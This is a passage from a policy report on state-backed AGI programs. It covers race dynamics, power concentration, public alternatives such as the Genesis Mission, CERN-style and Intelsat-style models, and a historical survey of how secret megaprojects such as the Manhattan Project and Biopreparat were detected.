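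The result depends heavily on the 2, which is invented. A government that valued winning alone at 9 points would need *p* to be above 50 percent. If it valued winning alone at more than 10, it would race whatever its rival did, making the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even though both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Aschenbrenner, who thinks the free world's survival depends on winning, might well choose a number that high.

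Another example in the same paper shows more clearly what a declaration might achieve. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. A government that cared only about survival would build superintelligence, but it should hold back if a credible Chinese promise lowered the chance of China building it to below 10 percent.

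The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a government that understood the danger would attack. A government could think AGI valuable enough to race for without thinking it dangerous enough to justify war with a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligent opponent. If he is right, AGI may offer no decisive advantage, which would remove both the reason to race and the trap.

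Hendrycks and colleagues agree that rivals would respond. They imagine the commission's program as a compound in the American desert, full of scarce chips and easy to see from space. Chinese leaders would expect it to lead to either American domination or an AI that nobody controlled, both of which would threaten China. Rivals could respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Harris and Harris also expect sabotage, but reply that a private company approaching superintelligence would provoke it just as surely. That reply is fair, but a public government program to gain a permanent advantage would make American intentions harder to deny.

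Supporters of a state program have a stronger argument about trust. According to Harris and Harris, no security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They point out that Russia secretly broke a treaty on medium-range missiles, and they think the technology to verify an AI agreement without trust is years away. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI but are similarly doubtful about a voluntary halt, because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. Katzke and Futerman reply that verification need not be perfect when the gains from restraint are so large. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) has since used a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The model can show that this outcome is possible, but it does not measure how much real governments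 value winning.

### Who would hold the power

A crash program might also give too few people too much power within their own country. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They found it very unclear whether merging Western efforts would be good or bad, and guessed that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. A later Forethought essay, *AGI and World Government*, describes an extreme case in which AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI decides what happens next for the whole world. Nobody could force the project to give up that power, though it could choose to.

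Merging would also have advantages. Hadshar and Davidson note that a single project would give spies fewer targets and might stop Western companies from racing each other. The effect on China is harder to predict, because a large American lead might persuade China that racing was hopeless or frighten it into going faster.

Aschenbrenner replies that power will be concentrated anyway, and that it is safer with an elected government than with a company. This is plausible for an ordinary weapon, which still depends on soldiers who can refuse an unlawful order. A government that no longer needed soldiers would lose that restraint, which is one of those he relies on. Harris and Harris concede that a political appointee running the project for four years might hold more power than any leader in history. They also admit that good security requires a small group, which concentrates power further.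 Neither view has been tested yet, because several American companies are still competing.

### What secrecy adds

Secrecy would make several of these dangers worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe it was ahead and go to war expecting to win. A hidden program would add to that confusion. A declaration that listed programs and their sizes would reduce it, though other governments would still have to guess how capable the models were.

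Secrecy can also keep a country's own politicians from knowing about a program. During the Second World War, Congress as a whole and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should probably not repeat this, and suggests the Senate should confirm an AGI project's most important officials. A public declaration would help, because a government that publicly tells Beijing a program exists also tells its own legislature. But the declaration would not establish who commands the program or who can stop it.

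Supporters of a state program want less secrecy than its nickname suggests. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that such a project would use too much energy to hide from China. Harris and Harris recommend as much transparency and democratic oversight as the government can manage, partly because this would attract allies. They mainly want to hide technical content and security details. For example, they favor remote sites partly because town records and public information requests could expose weaknesses in a data center's defenses.

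A government could follow most of that advice and still declare its program's location and size, but declaring the program's purpose would be much harder. Harris and Harris want the project to include operations against Chinese AI work from the first day. The government would have to either announce an attack or make a misleading declaration that left those operations out.

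## Proposals for keeping state-backed frontier AI civilian or open

A government that decides against a secret AGI program can still support frontier AI with public money and authority. The United States has a public program, the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science. Researchers have proposed international projects modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would instead leave AGI to companies whose shares people worldwide could buy. Some of these arrangements would reveal much more to rivals than others would, and a state could adopt any of them while also running a secret program.

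### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, a year after the commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison is partly institutional, since the Energy Department and its national laboratories grew out of the wartime project. Officials also likened the mission's scale to that of the Manhattan and Apollo projects (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*), but none of these comparisons is about secrecy.

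The order directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, commercial cloud services and government data in one platform. Scientists will use it to train models for particular sciences and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order does not mention AGI, but it describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, so a suspicious reader in Beijing could see Genesis as the public part of a larger effort.

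Most of the projects are ordinary research grants. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) puts the October awards at $159 million for larger projects and $96 million for early-career researchers. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the teams usually own what they invent and the government gets the right to use it. The department started a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, so some model weights may become public.

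Genesis has much less money than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, less than half a percent of the roughly $100 billion a year that an effort on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost today. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion, but in the form of computing time, access to models and similar help.

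Other federal agencies have promised more than $5 billion. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* puts the number of agencies at 20, while the later FedScoop article puts it at about 15. The Defense Department expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. If that plan and the Senate draft both take effect, the military will contribute nearly three times as much in 2027 as the Energy Department offices that lead the mission. One of the mission's 33 research challenges is to speed up the design of weapons components. Although a civilian department runs Genesis, declaring it a purely civilian program would be misleading.

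### What outsiders can see of Genesis

A foreign analyst can learn a lot from what the laboratories publish. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* reports that Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, about half for Genesis and the rest for the chipmaker AMD. A node is one server, and a year has 8,760 hours, so Lux must have about 400 servers. Servers of that type hold eight AI chips each, so Lux has about 3,200 chips, with roughly the computing power of 8,000 Nvidia H100s. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has more than 100 times as much. Running at a third of its peak speed, Lux would need about 14 months to perform the 10^26 operations of a very large training run, even if it did nothing else.

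Lux therefore doesn't threaten anyone's lead in AI, but in October 2025 the department announced a larger system, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. On the same assumptions, Solstice could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Even though the government has disclosed the machine and its size, other states would still have to take its word that the machine was for science.

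Less is public about the classified side of Genesis. The order requires the platform to follow the rules on classified information and calls for strict vetting of its users. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, takes part openly. In June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it developed with the help of AI. NNSA's July 2026 announcement of two supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, named their builder, chips and expected dates but didn't specify which classified work they would do, or how much.

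The order requires a yearly report to the president on the platform's capabilities, partnerships and results, but it does not require anyone to publish the report. Voluntary publication has limits too. China's LineShine, the fastest machine on the public Top500 list, first appeared there in June 2026, and the list's organizers said no other big Chinese system had been reported to them.

Japan was the Genesis Mission's first foreign partner. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* describes the June 2026 agreement, under which each country plans to invest $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and quantum computing, with access to American supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* reports that the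 contributions include data, computing and staff expertise as well as money, and that the two sides had not settled how to share important data. FedScoop printed each country's share as $500,000, evidently by mistake.

Japanese scientists will see parts of Genesis that are not described in press releases, but Japan is an ally and was not worried about a secret American program. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said future partners would be strong allies that share American values. That excludes China, the country a declaration would most need to reassure.

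Genesis is weak as an alternative because it could coexist with a secret AGI program and even supply it with trained staff. Its defenders could reply that so many agencies, companies and universities take part that officials would struggle to secretly turn the mission itself into a crash program. This is a good reply for the open projects, but it does not apply to a classified project at a weapons laboratory, where everyone involved has a security clearance.

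### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AFP reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026) that Trump had promised a body modeled on the Space Force. The new body is a task force of officials, while the Space Force is a military branch with its own troops and budget. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the task force will not function as an AI research laboratory.

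MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes Trump's announcement, which gives the force the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. The White House has released few details. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter under which the force will study risks to areas such as energy, finance and the water supply, and consider whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches. It has 120 days to report to the president. On December 3 its members met the companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the resulting deadlines, including one for each company to hire an outside auditor of model safety by the end of 2026.

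All this looks like coordination and light supervision, but Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed Clayton's appointment, said nobody yet knew what authority the new role would have. Foreign governments know even less. They can see that the head of American intelligence leads a body named after superintelligence, and that he told the Wall Street Journal "the risk of not being first is high". The administration could easily remove some of the doubt by publishing the charter and stating whether the force can commission or direct AI development.

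### A CERN for AI

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Each member has one vote on CERN's council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. The founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

An AI laboratory that copied these rules exactly would be the most visible option. Member states would jointly own the computers and models and have equal votes regardless of size, and anyone could download the weights. This would let rivals study the project without joining it, but it would also give terrorist groups the same access.

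People who call for a "CERN for AI" therefore often keep the name but drop some of the openness. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a European-led laboratory with different tiers of membership in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), proposing that only one highly secure international body be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would support it jointly and share the benefits, while everyone else observed a moratorium. The consortium would be nearly as closed as Los Alamos, although outsiders would know that it existed and what it was for.

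CERN's history with Russia shows how a rival can lose access to an international laboratory. CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War, and Russian institutes later helped build its largest accelerator. In November 2024 CERN ended its cooperation with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, though it kept an agreement with an international institute near Moscow. An AI laboratory might likewise exclude a rival's scientists during a crisis, when the rival would most want to know what was happening inside.

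Speed is a more practical problem. CERN approved its largest accelerator in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. If AGI is only a few years away, a company might build it while a new international laboratory is still hiring staff. Supporters can answer that an AI laboratory could rent data centers and would not need a 27-kilometer tunnel. Renting would save years of construction, but it would not get the United States or China to hand its best companies' work to a council where each had one vote.

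### The Intelsat model

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, and Rose Hadshar offer a model that takes account of American power. They argue that AGI would mainly have commercial uses, so a commercial organization is a better precedent than a bomb project or a physics laboratory. Intelsat began in 1964 with the United States and a group of mostly Western partners, and it owned and ran communications satellites for its members.

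Countries held shares in Intelsat and voted in proportion to them. The American member was Comsat, a private company created by Congress, which started with 61 percent. It could block any decision, but to pass important ones it needed the support of members holding another 12.5 percent. Other countries disliked this, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 allowed no member more than 40 percent of the votes. The United States accepted less control in return for a single global system with many paying members.

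Applied to AGI, this model would have the joint organization own the weights and members pay to use the finished system. Intelsat similarly owned the satellites, while each country owned the ground stations that communicated with them. Intelsat's history provides less guidance on security, because a country could not copy a satellite by leasing a telephone circuit, whereas a member's engineers might copy the weights if they could reach them. The organization would have to decide whether members could hold the weights or only send requests to a system that someone else guarded.

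Member governments would learn the project's budget, sites and goals from its board papers, but a rival that stayed out would learn much less. The Soviet Union was entitled to join Intelsat but refused, and in 1971 it set up a competing network, Intersputnik, with its allies. An AGI project of the United States and its allies could easily lead China to set up a competing project, because China would see its rivals pooling their chips, money and scientists.

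MacAskill and Hadshar treat Intelsat as proof that countries can share a technology of great commercial and strategic value, and that the United States gained more from sharing than it would have by acting alone. China joined in 1977 and the Soviet Union in 1991, 13 and 27 years after Intelsat was founded. Those would be very long delays for AGI. Intelsat's approach seems better at preventing secrecy among allies than at reassuring a rival.

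### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that one or more existing companies build AGI under rules set by their home country's government, with shares open to investors around the world. He also wants stronger corporate governance, protection against governments seizing the shares, and whatever international agreements prove feasible. He calls the model very imperfect but thinks it more practical than the alternatives if AGI comes soon, because stock markets, company law and contracts already exist.

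Shareholders would own the company and vote as the law and its charter allowed. Outside investors could have very little control, since founders of technology companies often keep shares with extra votes. The company would hold the model's weights. Investors would have a right to dividends but no right to inspect the model, just as a shareholder in an aircraft maker can't demand its blueprints.

Citizens and public funds in rival states could own shares too, unless the company's home government stopped them. The United States reviews foreign investments that might threaten national security, and it would probably object if a Chinese state fund wanted a large stake in a leading AI company. Small stakes without special access would be easier to permit. A Chinese fund with a small stake in an American company would profit if that company reached AGI, so the Chinese government would have slightly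 less reason to sabotage the company.

Wide share ownership makes commercial AI more visible but does little to expose covert use. Rivals could learn about a listed company's spending, large contracts and major risks from the accounts it must publish. But US securities rules forbid companies to put classified information in public filings, so a listed company could train a model for an intelligence agency without telling its shareholders, who would see only some revenue from government customers.

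A deeper objection is that shares give people money, while a government worried about AGI mainly fears losing its security. Owning 3 percent of a company would not make China feel safe if the company's product let the United States disarm it. The company's home government could also seize it once AGI looked decisive. Bostrom proposes strengthening investors' legal protections in advance to address this risk. Those protections might deter an ordinary expropriation, but they would be weakest in a national emergency.

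### Calls to renounce secret programs

Explicit proposals that states promise not to run secret AGI programs are rare. Critics usually warn governments against such programs without drafting a promise. Examples include Lawfare's warning about secret and militarized AGI development, and the arguments by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Katzke and Futerman against an American Manhattan Project for AGI.

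In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organization, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. This would rule out both public and secret superintelligence programs, but it would not clearly rule out a secret program to build AGI. No prominent proposal from 2024 to 2026 appears to include wording a government could use to tell its rivals that it has no secret AGI program and will not start one.

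A promise not to run a secret AGI program would have some effect inside the country that made it, though skeptics may think it worthless because a government that intended to cheat would readily sign it. An official ordered to start a hidden program could point to the promise, and a legislature could demand to know whether the program broke it. These effects depend on courts, legislatures and staff who can resist the government, so the promise would constrain some states more than others.

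### What a rival could learn

The table compares what a rival government could learn from each arrangement without spies or satellites. The CERN row describes a laboratory that followed CERN's original rules, including the one on publishing results.

| Option | Ownership and votes | Access to weights | What a rival could learn | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | US government directs it; teams usually own their inventions | Depends on the project; some may become public | Unclassified budgets, projects, partners and announced machines | Classified work and the real use of large machines |
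| CERN for AI | Member states own it; one vote each | Public | Nearly everything about the laboratory, even from outside | Members' separate national programs |
| MAGIC | Member states support it jointly | Closely guarded | Its existence and purpose; more if the rival joins | Most of the work, and any breach of the moratorium |
| Intelsat model | Member states hold shares and vote by size | The joint organization decides | As a member, the budget, sites and plans; otherwise far less | Members' separate national programs |
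| Open Global Investment | Shareholders own it and vote under company law | The company only | Published accounts, large investments and stated risks | Classified contracts |
| Renunciation alone | No change | No change | The promise itself | Everything the state chooses not to disclose |

All of these proposals leave room for a separate hidden program, so a state that wanted to reassure its rivals would also need to renounce such programs. The United States could do this without creating a new institution. The president could publish an unclassified version of the yearly Genesis report, list the machines that do classified AI work without describing the work, and state that no federal agency is running an AGI program outside the list. That statement would be the hardest part, because it would have to cover the Defense Department and every intelligence agency, and few officials are cleared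 to know about all of those agencies' programs.

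## How earlier secret megaprojects were detected or missed

Outsiders have taken anywhere from no time to about 17 years to learn of large secret projects. Governments have hidden such projects from the public and from enemies who thought them impossible, but they have had less success against rivals with well-placed spies. In six well-known cases, from the Manhattan Project to a Chinese chipmaking program that became public in December 2025, the decisive evidence usually came from insiders.

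### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project grew from a plan on paper in late 1942 to 125,310 workers at its peak in 1944. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) estimates from a once-secret personnel report that about 485,000 people had worked on it by the end of the war, at a cost of $2 billion. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at more than 500,000 over five years. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, construction crews lost an average of 20 percent of their workers every month. If Wellerstein's estimate is right, at least 360,000 people had left the project, with whatever they knew about it, before Japan surrendered.

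Most Manhattan Project workers knew little because the army let them see only their own part of the work, but they still talked. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) quotes the project's official history, which counts more than 1,500 leaks of classified information and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Careless talk caused most of the leaks. In 1943, investigators looked into Protestant ministers' sermons that mentioned the energy in uranium-235 and traced them to a harmless pamphlet from a Chicago Bible college.

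A newspaper came closer to exposing the project in March 1944. After a vacation in New Mexico, Cleveland Press columnist John Raper wrote about a guarded city called Los Alamos, with 5,000 to 6,000 residents, a scientific director named J. Robert Oppenheimer and reports of tremendous explosions. He did not mention an atomic bomb, and the story he found most interesting was about a beam that stopped aircraft engines. Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* that censors blocked a follow-up in Time magazine, and that Germany and Japan do not seem to have acted on the article. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* reports that Wellerstein considers the army's work on an atomic weapon to have been something of an "open secret" in Washington.

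German scientists had hints too, but dismissed them. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US Energy Department, reports that German physicists heard rumors of an Allied project but no German or Japanese spy got inside it. In August 1945, the Allies secretly recorded ten captured German physicists as they learned about Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, who had directed the German research, said at first that he didn't believe "a word of the whole thing", according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*.

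Yet the same men could recall several clues. One had received a letter in 1940 from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes with General Electric. About a year before Hiroshima, Heisenberg had heard that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. When a German official asked him whether that was possible, he said no with complete conviction. According to *Bomb Apologetics*, the physicists believed they were far ahead of the Allies, which would explain why they took so little notice of these clues.

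The Soviet Union, by contrast, received its first report of the atomic bomb effort in September 1941, according to OSTI, almost a year before the army set up the Manhattan Project. The source was probably John Cairncross, a British official's private secretary, though he later denied it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, an informant in the British civil service told Moscow within days of Britain's secret decision to begin research on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, later passed on weapon designs from Los Alamos. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were spying there at the same time, and none of the three knew about the others. Most of the spies had volunteered out of political conviction, and the Energy Department's historians think it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept them all out.

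The officials guarding the Manhattan Project's secrets did not know how badly they had failed. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes their 1944 claim to have prevented the loss of "any substantial amount" of information. Gibson (2025), in the Los Alamos article *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, names Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass as the confirmed spies of the time. Historians publicly identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. A government that signed a declaration while running a secret AGI program could be just as mistaken about what its rivals knew.

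### Missing publications

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a sign of the bomb project without help from spies. While serving in the air force, he tried to keep up with research on uranium. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he saw that foreign journals, which had regularly published articles on the subject before the war, no longer did. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, says he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that governments had classified the research because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to say so.

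American readers could have noticed the same thing. TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that *The Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, had so little new research to print that it was coming out once a month instead of twice.

Flyorov was right about the Americans, but his discovery may have made little difference. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Soviet spies had reported Allied interest in a bomb seven months earlier, so at most Flyorov confirmed what Moscow had already heard.

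Missing papers are also a poor guide to when a program began. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the project, describes physicists trying to stop publication by voluntary agreement in the spring of 1939. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and papers appeared freely for about another year. In April 1940 an American physicist, Gregory Breit, proposed a committee to control what scientific journals printed. Physicists were therefore restricting publication about two years before the army took charge of building a bomb, and anyone who dated the program from the first missing papers would have placed its start much too early.

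Flyorov also could not tell a large program from a small one. He inferred from the same silence that Germany was working on a bomb. But in June 1942, two months after his letter, German scientists told their government that a bomb would take at least three to five years to build, and the government dropped the idea.

For AI, missing papers would be even harder to interpret, because companies have commercial reasons to stop publishing. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without revealing its size or how it was trained, citing competition as well as safety. Silence would be stronger evidence of a secret program if it came from people who normally publish, such as a group of university researchers who all disappeared from conferences in the same year. A careful government could prevent even that silence by letting them continue to publish minor results.

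### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union concealed Biopreparat's real work for about 15 years, though the organization itself was not secret. It created Biopreparat around 1974, two years after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons and five years after the United States had renounced its own biological weapons. Biopreparat was officially a civilian organization that developed medicines and vaccines. Parts of it did so, but its scientists also worked on turning anthrax, plague and other diseases into weapons. At its height it employed more than 30,000 people at dozens of sites.

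Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program but did not know how large it was. Their best clue came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some prominent Western scientists found plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The spores had escaped from a military laboratory outside Biopreparat, the program's civilian side, so even analysts who guessed the cause of the outbreak could not have learned from it how large Biopreparat was.

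Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, provided that information after defecting to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to France. He could describe what the institutes were working on and how they fitted together. Satellite photographs could not have settled the question, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Inspections did not settle it at once either. When American and British officials toured several of the sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied everything. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, confirmed much of Pasechnik's account after leaving for the United States in 1992.

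### Iraq, Iran and Syria

Iraq hid part of a uranium enrichment program at a site that international inspectors regularly visited. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraqi scientists turned to electromagnetic separation, which uses a magnetic field to sort the lighter uranium-235 atoms from heavier uranium atoms. Several thousand people worked on the program, which probably cost billions of dollars. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, its main research center, and found it in order, while Iraqi scientists did undeclared work in other buildings there.

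Western analysts were not looking for electromagnetic separation in Iraq because few people expected anyone to revive it. The Manhattan Project had used the method to enrich uranium, but the United States gave it up after the war because it was so inefficient. Iraq's purchases did not reveal the method either. In March 1990 British customs officers seized capacitors bound for Iraq that were suitable for detonating a nuclear weapon. The seizure suggested that Iraq wanted a bomb, but it did not show how Iraq planned to enrich the uranium. Many parts of the separators were ordinary industrial goods that nobody was watching for.

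When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two Iraqi nuclear sites on its target list. Inspectors later found more than 20. They had access only because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in. A defector revealed that some of the separation equipment had survived the bombing, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the program the following month, about nine years after it had started.

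Iran's centrifuge program, which began in 1985 with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, remained secret for even longer. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a nuclear site near Natanz. Iran planned to make room there for about 50,000 centrifuges. Commercial satellite images soon confirmed the construction. In 2003 IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at an Iranian workshop and found particles of highly enriched uranium. Most of the particles seem to have arrived on second-hand Pakistani equipment, so they exposed Iran's supplier as well as its undeclared work.

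Iran was secretly building its second enrichment site, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about the site, apparently because it had realized that the site had been discovered. Four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed that their intelligence services had been watching Fordow for years. A state may therefore believe its program is still secret long after its rivals have found it.

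Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar in about 2001, with North Korean help, and disguised its shape with extra walls and a false roof. American analysts saw the building but could not work out what it was for. The decisive evidence came in 2007, when Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs of the interior from a Syrian nuclear official's computer. Israel bombed the building that September. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but IAEA inspectors who visited in June 2008 still found particles of processed uranium.

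### China's lithography project

The most useful precedent for a secret AGI program may be a Chinese effort to copy the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. These machines use light to print the tiny circuits on the most advanced chips. Only ASML sells them, for about $250 million each, and US pressure has kept it from selling any to customers in China.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a working prototype of a chipmaking machine, which a team including former ASML engineers had completed in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a chip. The government's target for making one was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Some recruits received identity cards in false names and recognized former colleagues who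 were also using aliases. The Chinese electronics company Huawei coordinated companies and research institutes employing thousands of engineers, and kept its own teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing.

Several parts of this effort had been visible for years. In 2019 China began offering semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. A former head of light-source technology at ASML moved to a Shanghai institute, where his team filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. Another institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. The project also needed parts from older ASML machines. Some came through second-hand markets, and the buyers sometimes hid their identities behind chains of intermediary companies.

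Well-informed outsiders still underestimated how far China had come. ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, but the prototype already existed. He may have meant a commercial machine, which is much harder to build. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a China watcher who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

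This case is less certain than the older ones because Reuters relied on anonymous sources and the Chinese government did not comment. Intelligence agencies may have known about the prototype before the journalists did. If work began with the recruitment drive in 2019, the project stayed out of public view for about six years.

### Which signs worked

The table gives approximate dates, and several of the sizes are unknown.

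| Project | Size | How long it stayed secret | Who found out, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 workers at its peak; $2 billion | From Moscow, not at all; from Germany and Japan, about 3 years | The Soviet Union, through spies; Flyorov, from missing papers |
| Biopreparat | Over 30,000 workers | About 15 years | Britain, from Pasechnik's defection |
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | Several thousand workers; probably billions of dollars | About 9 years | International inspectors, after a defector's report |
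| Iran's centrifuge program | Workforce unknown; room for about 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz and 3,000 at Fordow | About 17 years for the program; 2 to 3 years for Fordow | An exile group named Natanz; Western intelligence found Fordow |
| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | Unknown | About 6 years | Israel, reportedly from an official's computer |
| China's EUV project | Thousands of engineers; cost unknown | At most about 6 years | Reuters, from insiders |

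People were the best source of evidence because they could explain what a project was for. Some defected, spied or talked to reporters, while the Syrian official left his computer unprotected. The number of people involved mattered less than one might expect. The Manhattan Project had hundreds of thousands of workers, but its most damaging leaks came from Los Alamos, which had a couple of thousand staff at most by Wellerstein's count. Compartmentalization keeps construction workers from learning the secret, but it does little to prevent leaks by scientists who have to understand the design.

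Satellite images worked well for locating or confirming sites but much less well for determining their purpose. They supported the exile group's claim about Natanz, but they could not show what was inside Al Kibar or a Soviet vaccine plant. Analysts need a reason to suspect one building among thousands, and they often get it from a human source.

Purchases helped expose a secret project when it needed rare goods from a few sellers. They revealed less when the parts were common, as in Iraq, or when buyers used second-hand markets and intermediaries, as in China. Publications gave a clear warning in only one case, and the government that received it already had spies.

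Outsiders missed several of these programs more because of what they believed than because they lacked evidence. German physicists thought an Allied bomb was impossible during the war, and Western analysts thought electromagnetic separation was obsolete. A rival that does not believe AGI is near might similarly overlook a crash program, while one that expects AGI soon might mistake ordinary government data centers for signs of a secret program.

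### Secrets that nobody found

The secrets in the six cases lasted 0, 15, 9, 17, 6 and 6 years, counting the Manhattan Project as zero because Moscow knew from the start. Six discoveries in a total of 53 years imply roughly an 11 percent chance of discovery per year. If that chance stayed constant, a project would have about a 70 percent chance of remaining secret for three years and about a 30 percent chance for ten.

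The Manhattan Project took roughly three years from its formal creation to Hiroshima. A state that expected to reach AGI that quickly might accept the risk, since it would probably finish before it was discovered. The real chance of staying secret for three years may be lower, because some of the durations run until the public found out. American and Israeli intelligence, for example, may have known about Iran's centrifuges well before they became public in 2002.

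A bigger problem is selection bias. The list contains only projects that somebody discovered, which makes secrecy look harder than it is. Suppose states ran five more projects that each stayed secret for ten years and never came to light. The discovery rate would then be six in 103 project-years, or about 6 percent per year, and the estimated chance of keeping a secret for ten years would rise from 30 percent to about 55 percent. Nobody can rule this out by studying the known cases more closely, because those cases would look the same whether or not the undiscovered projects existed.

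*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) acknowledges this problem but gives reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain unknown. One is that states often want nuclear weapons for deterrence, which works only if others know about the weapons. Another is that new leaders or changed interests can lead a state to reveal old secrets, as in 1993, when South Africa's president announced that the country had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only South Africa and Israel were slow to announce them.

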